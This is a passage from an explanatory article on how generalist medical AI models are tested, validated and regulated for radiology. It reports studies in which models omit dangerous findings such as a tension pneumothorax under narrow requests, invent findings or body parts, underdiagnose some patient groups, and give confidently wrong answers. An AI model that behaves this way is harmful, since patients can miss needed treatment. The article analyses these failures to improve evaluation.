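The researchers also tried in-context learning with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt contained two worked examples of the same question, one typical and one atypical, in random order. A question about kidneys would come with one example answered "two" and another with a different answer, which should show the model that the textbook answer isn't the only one. Across 170 images, a clear gap in performance between typical and atypical anatomy remained. Wang and colleagues found that 16 balanced examples helped large models count the legs of a three-legged peacock, so more examples might also help with kidneys, but the researchers didn't test more than two.

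As well as asking for counts, the team wrote questions about clinical decisions for 70 of the images. In one, the model had to decide from an ultrasound scan whether a single neonatal resuscitation team would be enough for the delivery, which depends on the number of babies. On these questions, GPT-5 was right for 88.6% of the atypical images and 22.9% of the typical ones. It tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. Its average of about 56% is close to the 50% it would have scored by always choosing the cautious option. A clinic that tested the model only on patients with unusual anatomy would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

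The benchmark has only a few images for some variants, and it shows single slices of CT and MRI scans, whereas a radiologist would scroll through the whole series. The students had little radiology experience, so specialists would probably do better than the 83% in the table. Later models may also do better, although the Qwen results suggest that making models larger won't be enough on its own.

### Findings that nobody asked about

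A radiologist who is asked about a lung nodule and notices a collapsed lung will mention the collapsed lung. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models do the same. Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of scans, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart. Each model received every description three times, with instructions to report all clinically significant findings, to work up the nodule in detail, or to report only the nodule and mention nothing else.

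The inattentional gap is how much less often a model reports a dangerous finding under a narrow instruction than under an open one. It counts only cases where the model succeeds under the open instruction, which excludes those it couldn't handle at all. With the open instruction, four models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a nodule work-up, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The gaps ranged from 0.47 to 0.92. When told to report only the nodule, all four left out the dangerous finding every time.

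It is fair to object that models given the "only the nodule" instruction didn't fail, because they did what they were told. The objection is weaker for the work-up, because a doctor who asks for details about a nodule hasn't asked the model to leave out a tension pneumothorax. Shin replies that human inattentional blindness also comes from instructions, since people overlook the unexpected while they concentrate on an assigned task.

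Three larger models differed widely on 24 of the same descriptions. GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every valid answer to a narrow request, though only nine of its answers to the work-up request could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83% to 96%. In one case with a pneumothorax, GPT-5 assessed only the nodule, while Opus 4.8 began by flagging "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Both models could report a pneumothorax, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them to weigh a user's instructions against safety.

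Answer length also seems to matter. Answers to one narrow question about the nodule averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 under the open instruction, and almost always omitted the danger. As Shin added more questions about the nodule, answers grew longer, and Claude Haiku went from never mentioning the danger to mentioning it in 88% of cases. The OpenAI models still left it out.

In these tests, the dangerous finding was written into each description, so they measure whether models mention it, not whether they can see it in an image. Shin's test with images used 12 pictures, mostly chest X-rays, with a yellow star or a faint disc added over the lung. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count pairs of ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. The two Claude models mentioned it about half the time while counting. The star is only a stand-in for disease,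 and a pilot with real findings on ordinary X-rays was too unreliable to measure the effect. Language models also graded the answers, although two of them agreed closely.

A second model can catch many of these omissions. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions and GPT-4o mini's narrow reports, and told it to flag anything critical the reports left out. It caught the missing finding in all 24 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be as low as about 86%. It also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases with no second danger. If one narrow report in 100 omitted something dangerous, checking 1,000 reports at these rates would produce about 10 real alerts and 124 false ones. Only about one alert in 13 would matter, and busy doctors may start to ignore the alerts.

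### Patients that the average hides

Suppose an emergency department tests its model on 200 X-rays with a pneumothorax. In 160 of them, a doctor has already inserted a chest drain, and the model finds 152 of these (95%), partly because it has learned to associate drains with pneumothoraces. It finds only 20 of the 40 without a drain (50%). Its overall sensitivity is 86% (172 of 200), but it misses half of the patients without a drain, who are the ones who still need treatment.

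Researchers call this hidden stratification, meaning that a good average hides a subgroup, or stratum, in which the model does badly. It is easy to overlook because every one of those X-rays is labelled simply "pneumothorax". In the anatomy benchmark, GPT-5 scored 43.9% on atypical images overall but got every image wrong for 16 of the 34 variants. When every variant counts equally, regardless of how many images it has, GPT-5's gap between typical and atypical anatomy widens from 36.0 to 46.3 points.

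Age, sex and race are easier to check because hospitals often record them. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared results across such groups for CheXzero, a CLIP-type chest X-ray model, using five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, CheXzero had AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938 for three findings, as good as or better than three board-certified radiologists. But its rate of underdiagnosis, which means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong, differed much more between patient groups than the radiologists' rate did.

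In MIMIC, the largest collection, CheXzero underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than others, and Black women more often still. Women aged 18 to 40 had an underdiagnosis rate about 20 points higher than women over 80. The groups it underdiagnosed most were also the ones it least often wrongly labelled ill. This suggests that the model generally gives these patients lower disease scores, so a single cut-off for everyone misses more of them and raises fewer false alarms. A separate cut-off for each group might narrow the gap, but a hospital would need enough patients in every group to set one.

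Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings in the Spanish collection on which the model did reasonably well overall. The gap between men and women was larger than 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was larger than 20 points for 45. The largest gap, 100 points between the age groups for breathing tubes in the neck, is based on only 163 images spread over all ages, so it may reflect a handful of patients.

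The gaps between patient groups may arise partly because the encoder picks up the patient's sex and race. A linear probe on CheXzero's features identified sex with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, whereas radiologists were barely better than chance at identifying race. This shows that the features contain the information, but not that the model uses it to make a diagnosis. Adding the patient's demographic group to the text prompt reduced the gaps for some findings but not for pneumonia.

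Specialist models have the same problem. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* notes that earlier chest X-ray classifiers also underdiagnosed women and Black patients, most of all those who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group. Yang's team compared CheXzero, a generalist model, with a conventional classifier of similar overall accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on MIMIC, the collection it was trained on, but the classifier generally had smaller gaps on the four collections from other hospitals.

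Another design keeps the case the same and changes only the patient's description. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* presented 286 published radiology cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Simple prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, while prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none, although overall accuracy was about the same. Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of the ten. With four racial and ethnic groups, chance alone would give two or three, so this is modest evidence that the models disadvantage one group. The results are better evidence that a prompt's wording can change which patients get the wrong diagnosis without changing overall accuracy.

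### Fluent text and the "basilar ganglia"

In May 2024, Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of medical models, and showed a head CT report that one of them had written. The report described an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning an old stroke. The brain has basal ganglia, which are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem, but it has no basilar ganglia. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that Bryan Moore, a neurologist, caught the error after the research paper's more than 50 authors had missed it.

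Google first changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without comment, then restored the original word with an explanation. The caption in Corrado and Barral (2024), *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, now describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and states that the report's meaning is unchanged. This defense has some merit, because the model had found a real stroke that the original radiologist's report left out, and a neurologist would probably guess which structure it meant. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the US hospital group Providence, disagreed and told The Verge, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Treatment for a problem in the basilar artery is typically very different from treatment for one in the basal ganglia.

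The episode shows why errors in fluent text are hard to notice. "Basilar" is common in reports on head scans, so a language model can easily produce it. The sentence has the right length, grammar, tone and vocabulary. An unsure junior doctor might hesitate or add a question mark, but the model's report showed no sign of doubt.

The invented name was a minor fault compared with others in the same project. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), a radiologist compared Med-Gemini's reports on 92 head and neck CT studies with the originals and found that 53% of the model's reports would have led to acceptable care. Among the reports that would have led to the wrong care when the original would not, about half missed a finding and the other half invented one, such as a cyst or bleeding around the brain. Newer models have replaced Med-Gemini, but an invented haemorrhage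 in a well-written report would be just as hard to spot today without looking at the scan.

### Do more accurate systems make fewer dangerous errors?

*Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, December 2026) summarises a study in *npj Digital Medicine* as showing that larger and more elaborate systems are more accurate on average but raise the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. The results of that study, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), support a narrower claim.

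Wind and colleagues gave 34 language models 200 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could seriously harm a patient and had written a short note explaining each correct answer. The team counted an error as contradicting the evidence when the chosen option conflicted with that note. They measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly and checking how consistently the model chose the same option. They classed an error as dangerously overconfident when the model chose one of the harmful options with a consistency score of at least 0.80.

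| Average of 34 models (% of questions) | Correct | High-risk error | Contradicts the evidence | Dangerously overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 73.5 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| With one search of a radiology reference site | 76.0 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
| With a multi-step search and written evidence report | 78.1 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| With as much retrieved text as fits in the prompt | 74.0 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
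| With the radiologist's note | 94.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The multi-step search made the models more accurate than a single search, but it raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%, or by about five questions in 200. This is where accuracy and safety really diverged in the study. Contradictions of the evidence fell, and dangerous overconfidence was no higher than without any search. Compared with the question alone, the multi-step search made 18 models more dangerously overconfident and 14 less.

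The models' confidence was of little use for spotting dangerous answers. Without search, their average confidence was 94.9% when they were right and 87.8% when they made a high-risk error. With multi-step search, the figures were 96.8% and 93.0%. Across all tests, more accurate models were also more confident in their wrong answers, by about 0.4 points for each extra point of accuracy. Checking only the answers a model is unsure about would therefore miss most dangerous errors.

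Agreement between models is not a reliable safeguard either. Wind's team had groups of three models vote on answers. Without search, all three chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. On one question, all 34 models were wrong. Two models that make the same error about a disease would not correct each other, which tempers the good result for Shin's second model. That model only had to find information already in the text it was given.

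The radiologist's note helped far more than any search, but the radiologist who wrote it knew the right answer, so its benefit is an upper limit. A second radiologist agreed with only 59.8% of the high-risk labels, so the danger labels are partly a matter of opinion. The study also included no images, so it doesn't show how often a misread scan leads to the same kind of confident error.

### What doctors do with a wrong answer

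The usual safeguard is a doctor who reviews the model's output. Automation bias weakens this safeguard, because people tend to accept what an automated system produces and check it less carefully, especially when the system is usually right. Shah gives the example of a tool that turns doctors' shorthand into instructions for patients. After it has correctly expanded "ASA" to "aspirin" many times, the doctor stops reading the patient's version and won't notice when the tool interprets "ASA" as a score used in anaesthesia.

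Shin cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice attached. Those given inaccurate advice performed about 40% worse than those given accurate advice. Part of that difference is the benefit of being told the right answer, so the harm compared with having no advice is probably smaller. The effect was similar in size whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague, so the doctors were influenced by a plausible suggestion rather than by any special trust in machines. A generalist model can attach such a suggestion to every scan.

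Doctors also miss rare findings and findings they weren't asked about. In a well-known experiment that Shin describes, researchers added a picture of a gorilla, about the size of a matchbook, to a chest CT and asked radiologists to look for nodules. Only 17% of the radiologists mentioned the gorilla, though many of the others had looked straight at it. In another, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists asked whether a patient had melanoma overlooked signs of iron poisoning in the eye. Missing a harmless gorilla is not the same as missing a disease, but the second result is a real clinical failure. A model that leaves out half of the unasked findings may therefore be no worse than a doctor concentrating on something else. People did better on rare anatomy, where even the medical students were right about twice as often as GPT-5.

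A model and a doctor protect a patient best when they miss different things. But if the doctor asks only about a nodule, the model's answer is narrower and keeps the doctor's attention on the nodule, so both can miss the same problem elsewhere in the scan. Radiologists could avoid this by reading the scan before they open the model's report, but they would lose much of the time the model was supposed to save.

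## How can one model be validated for many clinical uses?

A doctor who reviews a model's answers will miss some of its errors, so a hospital needs evidence of how often the model is wrong before patients depend on it. Clinical validation has three parts. Accuracy testing compares the model's answers with a reference standard, such as the agreed reading of several radiologists. External validation repeats the comparison at other hospitals. Studies of the effect on care measure whether patients do better when their doctors use the model.

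Each part gives evidence about one use. The emergency department might show that its tool finds 90% of pneumothoraces on chest X-rays, but that figure does not measure how well the tool finds rib fractures, and it may not hold at a clinic with older scanners. The effect on care also depends on what staff do with the answer. An alert that moves an X-ray to the top of a radiologist's list speeds up treatment only if somebody is free to insert a chest drain. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the LungIMPACT trial as evidence that improving one diagnostic step does not remove later delays unless the later steps also gain capacity.

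Ye and colleagues reviewed more than 200 publications, mostly on AI for three-dimensional scans, and matched each kind of claim to the test it needs. A benchmark on the developer's own data can show that a method is feasible, tests at other hospitals can show that it is robust, and studies with doctors can show that it is usable. Only a prospective study, which follows new patients as they arrive, can support a claim that it is ready for use. Many of the studies showed feasibility, fewer showed robustness, and only a limited number measured benefit to care. The review of 705 adaptation studies rated none of them as high-strength evidence.

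Muneer and colleagues recommend that a hospital run a silent trial before it starts using a model. In a silent trial, the model runs on live patients, but doctors do not act on its output. NeuroVFM's week at Michigan was a silent trial. Its sensitivity for critical findings was 86.5%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 91%. That is reasonably precise for critical findings as a group, but the 155 patients who had one are too few to give a useful figure for each diagnosis.

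A silent trial cannot measure the effect on care because it leaves care unchanged. A controlled trial can, but it may need thousands of patients. If 10% of patients with a pneumothorax wait too long for treatment and the tool would cut that to 8%, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs about 3,200 such patients in each of its two groups. A similar trial for rib fractures would need a separate set of patients.

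### The same accuracy in different patients

Even for one finding, the probability that a positive result is correct depends on how common the finding is among the patients tested. The table shows results for a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity applied to 1,000 patients.

| Patients who have the finding | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are wrong |
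|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |

Where half the patients are ill, a doctor can take the model's positive result seriously but cannot send a patient home on a negative one. Where 1% are ill, as in screening, the model gives 11 false alarms for every correct one, but a negative result is very reassuring. A department could use the same model to confirm disease in one clinic and rule it out in another, but a study of one use would not support the other.

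The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are fixed, but they may change. Patients at a screening clinic tend to have earlier and subtler disease than patients referred by a doctor. Muneer and colleagues ask whether a model validated for its sensitivity in screening would keep its specificity in a triage service where many patients are ill.

### How many cases the evidence takes

A standard formula gives the number of positive cases, n, needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d at 95% confidence:

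n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, a hospital needs about 139 positive cases (n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). A margin of 10 points requires only 35, but then the hospital could not distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%.

Suppose a generalist model covers 20 findings, and the hospital wants a separate estimate for each combination of three scanner makers and four patient groups, because a model can do well on average but badly in one group. That makes 20 × 3 × 4 = 240 cells. At 139 positive cases per cell, the hospital needs about 33,000 in total. If a finding appears on 1% of scans, each cell needs a random sample of about 13,900 scans to get 139 positive ones.

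One scan can count towards all 20 findings, which makes the total more manageable. If each finding had a prevalence of 1%, the hospital would need 13,900 scans for each of the 12 combinations of scanner and patient group, or 166,800 scans altogether. But a radiologist would still have to check every scan for every finding, which comes to 3.3 million judgements. Searching old reports for positive cases takes much less reading, but it favours cases that a radiologist noticed, so the test may contain too few subtle ones.

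*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, an October 2026 study, tested a model on 78 clinical tasks, with up to 1,000 cases per task. The model gives a probability for each answer option. Even a random sample of 1,000 cases would include only about ten with a finding that has a prevalence of 1%. For some tasks the researchers added extra rare cases, which helps to measure sensitivity, but the share of alarms that are correct then no longer matches that in any clinic. The tasks with three-dimensional scans had only 81 to 436 imaging studies each. If half of 81 imaging studies are positive, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

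Requiring a model to pass many tests can also make an adequate model likely to fail at least one. The power of a test is the chance that an adequate model will pass it. If a hospital runs 20 independent tests with 90% power each, an adequate model passes all of them only 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test needs 98.9% power, which takes roughly 70% more cases.

The hospital could instead approve the model for whichever findings pass. It would then wrongly reject about two sound uses out of 20, which is tolerable, but it would be more likely to approve an inadequate use by chance. If the model were inadequate for all 20 findings and each test had a 5% chance of passing an inadequate use, the hospital would approve at least one 64% of the time. Both calculations treat the tests as independent, but the findings share patients and a model, so the true figures would probably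 be less extreme.

Rare, serious errors are even harder to rule out. If a model makes no dangerous errors in 100 cases, its true error rate e could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence (the solution to (1 − e)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no dangerous errors, or about 4,700 with one.

### Questions that nobody listed

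The count of 240 cells is based on a fixed list of 20 findings, but if a model accepts typed requests, users can ask about findings that aren't on the list. When the 2023 proposal for generalist medical AI appeared, Michael Moor told Stanford News (2023) that future devices might do "maybe a thousand tasks", including some that developers had not anticipated. At 139 positive cases each, a thousand tasks would need 139,000 positive cases for one type of scanner and one group of patients, and nobody can collect cases in advance for the unanticipated tasks.

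Regulators face the same problem. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, Aldo Badano, who directs the agency's research on imaging and software reliability, said that generative AI's open-ended inputs and outputs make it difficult to define a product's intended use, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledges that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in DHInsights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026).

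Even a listed task can be worded in many ways, and reordering the answer options or narrowing the request can change a model's answer. A test result therefore applies to the model with the prompts used in testing. If doctors type their own questions, the hospital has to test a realistic sample of them, and that sample will go out of date as doctors find new uses.

Free-text answers also need marking. Using a language model as the judge saves doctors' time, but its errors distort the scores. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right 90% of the time will score 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 74%. The judge therefore understates the accuracy of both models and narrows the gap between them from 10 points to 8.

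According to *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), "Validation on someone else's task does not transfer", so evaluators should check an AI judge against doctors' scores on each new task. They should compare the judge's agreement with doctors to the doctors' agreement with one another, and test whether the judge favours longer answers, AI-written answers, or answers from its own model family. A judge therefore reduces the marking doctors must do for each task but does not eliminate it.

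### When the model changes

When a generalist model is updated, every clinical task it performs needs retesting, whereas a specialist pneumothorax model needs retesting only for pneumothorax. This is because all of the generalist's tasks use the same weights, and a training step that improves one task can make another worse. Changes outside the weights can also require retesting. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that any change to a model, prompt, knowledge base or rule should count as a new version, and that developers should identify everything that depends on the changed component before release.

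The hospital may not control when the model changes. It can keep an open model such as MedGemma frozen, but many products run on a model that another company supplies. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the FDA's paper raises the possibility that the model's developer, not the device's maker, will initiate a change.

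Rerunning a stored set of labelled cases takes little work, since radiologists have already read them, but interpreting the result is harder. Suppose the old version of a model found 125 of 139 pneumothoraces and the new one finds 118, missing 12 that the old one found and finding 5 that it missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 17 cases would still occur about 14% of the time, so the hospital could not tell whether the five-point drop in sensitivity was real or due to chance. Across 20 findings, a 5% significance threshold would flag at least one apparent decline 64% of the time when nothing had changed, assuming independent tests.

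Testing a new model version on stored cases cannot replace evidence about its effect on care, because doctors may respond differently to changes in the wording or length of its answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that results from a trial of one model version on a narrow task may not apply to another version, another task or less experienced users. A two-year trial could easily end after a newer version has replaced the model it tested.

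### Checking one patient's outputs against each other

A generalist model gives several outputs for the same patient, and these should agree. If its report describes a pneumothorax on the left, it should answer "yes" when asked whether a pneumothorax is present, and any outline it draws should be on the left. Ye and colleagues call for such case-level checks as part of cross-task evaluation. They add that a risk estimate should fit the amount of disease described, and that a system using several tools should reveal any earlier failure.

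A hospital can check whether a model's yes/no answer about a finding agrees with its written report. No radiologist has to supply the right answer, so the hospital can run the check on every patient, including those with rare findings. The check only catches errors that the two outputs don't share. If the yes/no answer and the report each miss 10 of 100 pneumothoraces, the check flags all 20 misses when they occur in different patients and none when they occur in the same patients.

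| Of 100 patients with a pneumothorax | Both outputs miss it | Only one output misses it | Missed "yes/no" cases that the check flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 1 | 18 | 9 of 10 |
| Errors are mostly shared | 8 | 4 | 2 of 10 |

A generalist model computes both outputs from the same encoded image, so the second row is probably closer to the truth. If the encoder loses a thin line of air, the report and the yes/no answer will both describe the lung as normal. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that both outputs are right, though a disagreement is still good evidence of an error.

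Ye and colleagues want developers to test each task even if a model's outputs are consistent. Each task would keep its own claim, target population, imaging process, reference standard and measure of success. Developers would also compare the generalist model with a strong specialist model or with usual care on each task, using criteria fixed in advance. Current benchmarks mostly report accuracy, grounding in the image and safety as separate scores, and few show whether an early error spreads to later outputs.

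### Borrowing evidence from related findings

A hospital with few cases of one finding can also use its results on similar ones. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The estimate for the rare finding becomes a weighted average:

estimate = w × (its own result) + (1 − w) × (average of the related findings), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much true sensitivity typically varies between findings, and s is the standard error of the rare finding's own result. Suppose the model caught 14 of 20 cases of a rare finding (70%) and averages 90% sensitivity on related findings. With τ at 5 points and s at 6.7 points, w is 0.36 and the pooled estimate is 83%. Pooling shrinks the margin of error from about 13 points to 8, about what 56 cases would give without pooling.

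If the model really finds only 70% of these cases, though, pooling has hidden the problem. Pooling is reliable only when a model performs similarly across findings, and results often suggest that medical models do not. GPT-5, for instance, failed completely on some anatomical variants but not on others. If sensitivities differ by 30 points between findings, w rises to 0.95 and the related findings contribute almost nothing. Pooling therefore saves the most test cases when a model's performance is already predictable.

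Muneer and colleagues propose widening a model's scope in stages, which would at least make pooling more defensible. Developers would begin with one type of image and one part of the body, and establish performance on several clinical tasks there. They would then add other types of image for the same organ, or other organs with the same type of image. Each extension would be similar to what had already been tested, and the developers would set the clinical goals and acceptable errors again each time. Even small steps call for caution, because in the brain-scan alignment test a new display format alone was enough to make a fine-tuned MedGemma fail.

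### A fixed list of permitted tasks

When a model has an unlimited set of possible uses, a hospital can restrict which ones it allows. Xu and colleagues describe software that keeps a register of what they call clinical AI skills. Each skill has a card listing its task, intended patients, inputs, exclusions, validation evidence, known failures and version. The software blocks any request outside the registered scope. It could, for example, stop a CT screening skill from running on a scan whose settings fall outside the range its developers validated.

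A simple rule can check scan settings exactly because they are recorded as data. Checking a typed question requires another model to decide what the user is asking for, and that model will make mistakes. Suppose doctors send 10,000 questions a month, 10% of them about uses that haven't been validated. If the filter stops 95% of those, doctors will still get 50 unvalidated answers a month that look just like the validated ones. If it also wrongly refuses 2% of the permitted questions, that adds 180 refusals a month, and doctors may start rewording their questions to get past the filter.

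Replacing the text box with a menu would remove these errors, but the model could no longer take on a new task from a description or a few examples, which was the main attraction of generalist models in the 2023 proposal. The hospital would have a specialist product built on a general model, possibly with lower development costs. A menu also would not address findings that nobody asked for.

### A coordinator with separate specialists

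Muneer and colleagues would use a general model only to receive the request, choose among separately tested specialist models and combine their results. They point to an oncology agent from Ferber's group, which calls tools for reading tissue slides and searching medical knowledge. They report that its decision-making accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 needed tools for these cases, but not evidence of safety across many uses, because the agent was compared only with GPT-4 without tools and not with doctors or a modern generalist model.

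A hospital that uses specialist models can replace one without retraining the others. Testing them still takes just as many cases, since 20 specialists for 20 findings need 139 positive cases in each cell. The coordinator also adds errors. If it sends 95% of cases with the disease to the right specialist, and that specialist detects 90% of them, the system detects 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, assuming that the misdirected cases are all missed. *Agentic AI in medicine*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends testing the final answer and also whether the system chooses suitable tools, retrieves relevant evidence and recovers from failures.

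Xu and colleagues add that two validated skills may be incompatible if they assume different populations, time periods or anatomical definitions. A bone-density model validated on adults over 50 might pass its result to a fracture-risk model validated only on women. Each could be accurate in its own study, but together they would give men in their sixties a risk score that nobody has tested. A combined pathway therefore needs its own evidence. Their osteoporosis example has nine skills, which makes 36 possible pairs.

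Xu and colleagues propose using a fixed diagram to set the order of steps, instead of letting a language model choose freely, which limits the combinations that need testing to the routes in the diagram. For example, a routine CT scan might lead to an estimate of osteoporosis risk. Low-risk patients could receive education, while high-risk patients would go on to diagnostic support and a fracture-risk assessment, and a clinician would confirm or reject the resulting plan. If two outputs conflicted, the software would send the case for reconciliation or review instead of averaging them.

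Xu and colleagues offer a specification and do not claim that nine validated modules already work. They also state that their software cannot make an unvalidated model safe. They propose testing each skill, then running a silent deployment, then a prospective study and finally monitoring. They warn that a technically correct safeguard can fail if it produces too many alerts. Ye and colleagues found relatively few studies of such systems that measured whether the agent chose the correct tool, detected failures or reduced doctors' work. A better-supported example they describe, DosimeTron, has results from 597 scans of 378 patients, but it does only one job, estimating radiation doses from PET/CT scans.

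### Monitoring after deployment

Testing can continue after a hospital starts using a model. The FDA's discussion paper describes three ways a maker could do this: rerun benchmarks periodically against preset thresholds, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, or watch for signs that performance is drifting. Unlike any test before launch, monitoring covers the questions that doctors actually ask.

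Its weakness is again the small number of positive cases. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 1% of which show a certain finding, and radiologists carefully reread a random 1,000 of them each year. About ten of those will be positive. If the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the expected number of misses in the sample rises from one to two. But two or more misses would occur 26% of the time even if sensitivity had not fallen. Collecting 139 positive cases this way would take nearly 14 years. The model would miss about 20 more patients a year across the hospital, and some of those misses would go unnoticed if doctors had relied on its answer.

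By sharing results, a hundred hospitals that each reread 1,000 X-rays a year would reach 139 positive cases in about seven weeks. The American College of Radiology runs a registry for sharing results across hospitals. Its February 2026 comments to the FDA, *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition*, proposed making participation in an independent national registry a condition for radiology products that skip premarket review. The registry would compare sites and report results by patient group. A national average could still hide a problem at one hospital, such as the model performing badly on images from a new scanner.

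Rereading also needs funding, and the American College of Radiology points out that US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. It adds that small practices often have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. Muneer and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16% of hospitals had a system-wide policy for governing AI. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes universal monitoring requirements. According to MedTech Dive, it argues that existing quality rules already provide strong mechanisms and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation.

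### An examination, or evidence for every use?

It is impractical to test a generalist model fully for every use, so some experts would assess it more like a doctor, with a broad examination followed by supervision. *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems* (Rajpurkar and Topol, 2025) sets out such a route. Bressman and colleagues would adapt the licensing of advanced practitioners, such as nurse practitioners. In an editorial on their proposal, Rittenberg (2025) accepts that existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools, but notes that generative models may work in many settings and make errors resembling human lapses of knowledge or judgement. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a possible national review board that could certify a clinical model and later withdraw the certificate.

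In its paper, the FDA explores a similar approach without adopting it. A model would be examined on clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and performance across different patients, then tested on real or realistic cases, possibly while running silently in a clinic. The standard might be a panel's consensus or a median clinician's performance. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, doubts that it would do so readily. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), she recalls that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar exchange for some devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to use it.

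Medical schools do not test students on every illness, and the argument for an examination is that a model need not be tested on every task either. This assumes that the tested tasks are a fair sample of all the tasks. By the same reasoning as for error-free cases, if a model passed 78 tasks drawn at random from a thousand, up to about 4% of the thousand could still be unsafe. That would be more than 30 tasks, and the examination would not identify them. Benchmarks are also far from random samples, since researchers choose tasks for which labelled data exist. Examiners can assume that a doctor who recognises a collapsed lung on one screen will recognise it on another, but the brain-scan test suggests that they cannot assume this of a model.

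Ye and colleagues want evidence for each use, arguing that broad coverage does not prove competence if a model performs poorly on important tasks. Muneer and colleagues warn that claims of general capability may lead hospitals to unknowingly use a model for tasks it wasn't tested on. Many radiologists made a similar argument about companies when a manufacturer asked the FDA to let firms with one cleared image-analysis product skip review for certain others. They told the American College of Radiology that one clearance does not show that a company can handle other body areas, types of scan or findings.

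Their position mainly disadvantages patients with rare diseases. If each use requires 139 positive cases, a tool for a condition with ten recorded patients can never be validated, and those patients may have to rely on a doctor who has never seen the disease. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, writing on behalf of business, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. The case for accepting weaker evidence is strongest when a doctor can check the suggestion against something other than the scan, such as a blood test, and weakest when the answer leads straight to treatment.

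The FDA's paper combines parts of both positions. The agency would examine general competence but judge the finished product on its intended use and in proportion to its risk. Lenz notes that the agency leaves sample sizes open and asks for advice on them. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency had received more than 500 comments by November, and commenters disagreed on how best to regulate these products.

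## What have regulators approved, and for which uses?

The FDA still judges each product by its intended use, though it is considering examining generalist models the way medical boards examine doctors. By December 2026 it had allowed several companies to sell software built on broad models, each for a fixed list of findings. Report-drafting tools from Aidoc and Harrison.ai would cover far more, but the FDA had not yet cleared either.

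### What a maker has to prove

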